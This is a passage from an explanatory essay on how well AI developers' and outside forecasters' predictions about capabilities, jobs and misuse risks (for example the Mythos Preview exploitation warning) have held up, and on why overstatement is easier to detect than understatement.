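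Another reason is that forecasters extended a straight line while developers' methods were changing. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had outpaced a straight-line trend starting in 2023. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI could not tell from the data which accelerating curve fitted best, so the next extrapolation could also be wrong, either too high or too low.

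Companies have been better at predicting their models' abilities than their economic effects. Their statements about faster research were closer to METR's finding than most outsiders' were. Their statements about jobs went further than the evidence supported, and Altman and Suleyman have both corrected themselves. Executives can see unreleased models, but they have no special insight into how a hospital or an insurance office will use them. These forecasts are too few to support a firm rule, though, and almost all the recent ones cover a period of unusually fast AI progress, when a forecaster who always guessed high would have looked accurate.

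The boldest forecasts will soon be testable. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, which would mean by about November 2027. She presented this as the result of simple assumptions, and Mowshowitz listed ways it could fail, such as wrong estimates or unexpected bottlenecks. If AI research in late 2027 is only about twice as fast as in 2025, the extrapolation will have been overstated.

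### Which claims anybody checks

These cases are a biased sample. Epoch AI reviewed Mythos Preview because the announcement had caused an uproar, and people remember GPT-2 because the alarm was public. Companies also make many claims in system cards, for example that a model poses little risk in some respect, and hardly anyone checks them later. If most of those claims are accurate, the well-known cases make developers look less reliable than they are.

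Overstatement is also easier to discover than understatement. Anyone can notice that a predicted disaster hasn't happened, but finding an understatement usually requires access to internal data or disclosure by the developer. METR found Anthropic's understatement because the company gave it access, and the eleven-month gap in the filters is known because Anthropic reported it. A developer that gave no outside access and disclosed nothing would have no known understatements. The list of understated risks is therefore probably too short, and Anthropic's prominence on it partly reflects its openness.

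Precautions can make a sound warning look exaggerated. If Project Glasswing led companies to repair thousands of flaws, the attacks those flaws would have allowed never happened, so a low number of attacks would not show that the warning was wrong. Defenders of a warning can abuse this argument, because it could excuse any false alarm. It therefore needs some evidence that the precaution had an effect, such as repairs to flaws that an attacker could have used.

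A more direct comparison may be possible when someone releases a publicly downloadable model as good at exploitation as Mythos Preview, because its maker will not be able to limit who uses it or send risky requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's index can show when such a model becomes available. If successful attacks then rise sharply, Anthropic's warning about harm will look justified. Otherwise, either the warning was too strong or the repairs companies made in 2026 went further than expected.
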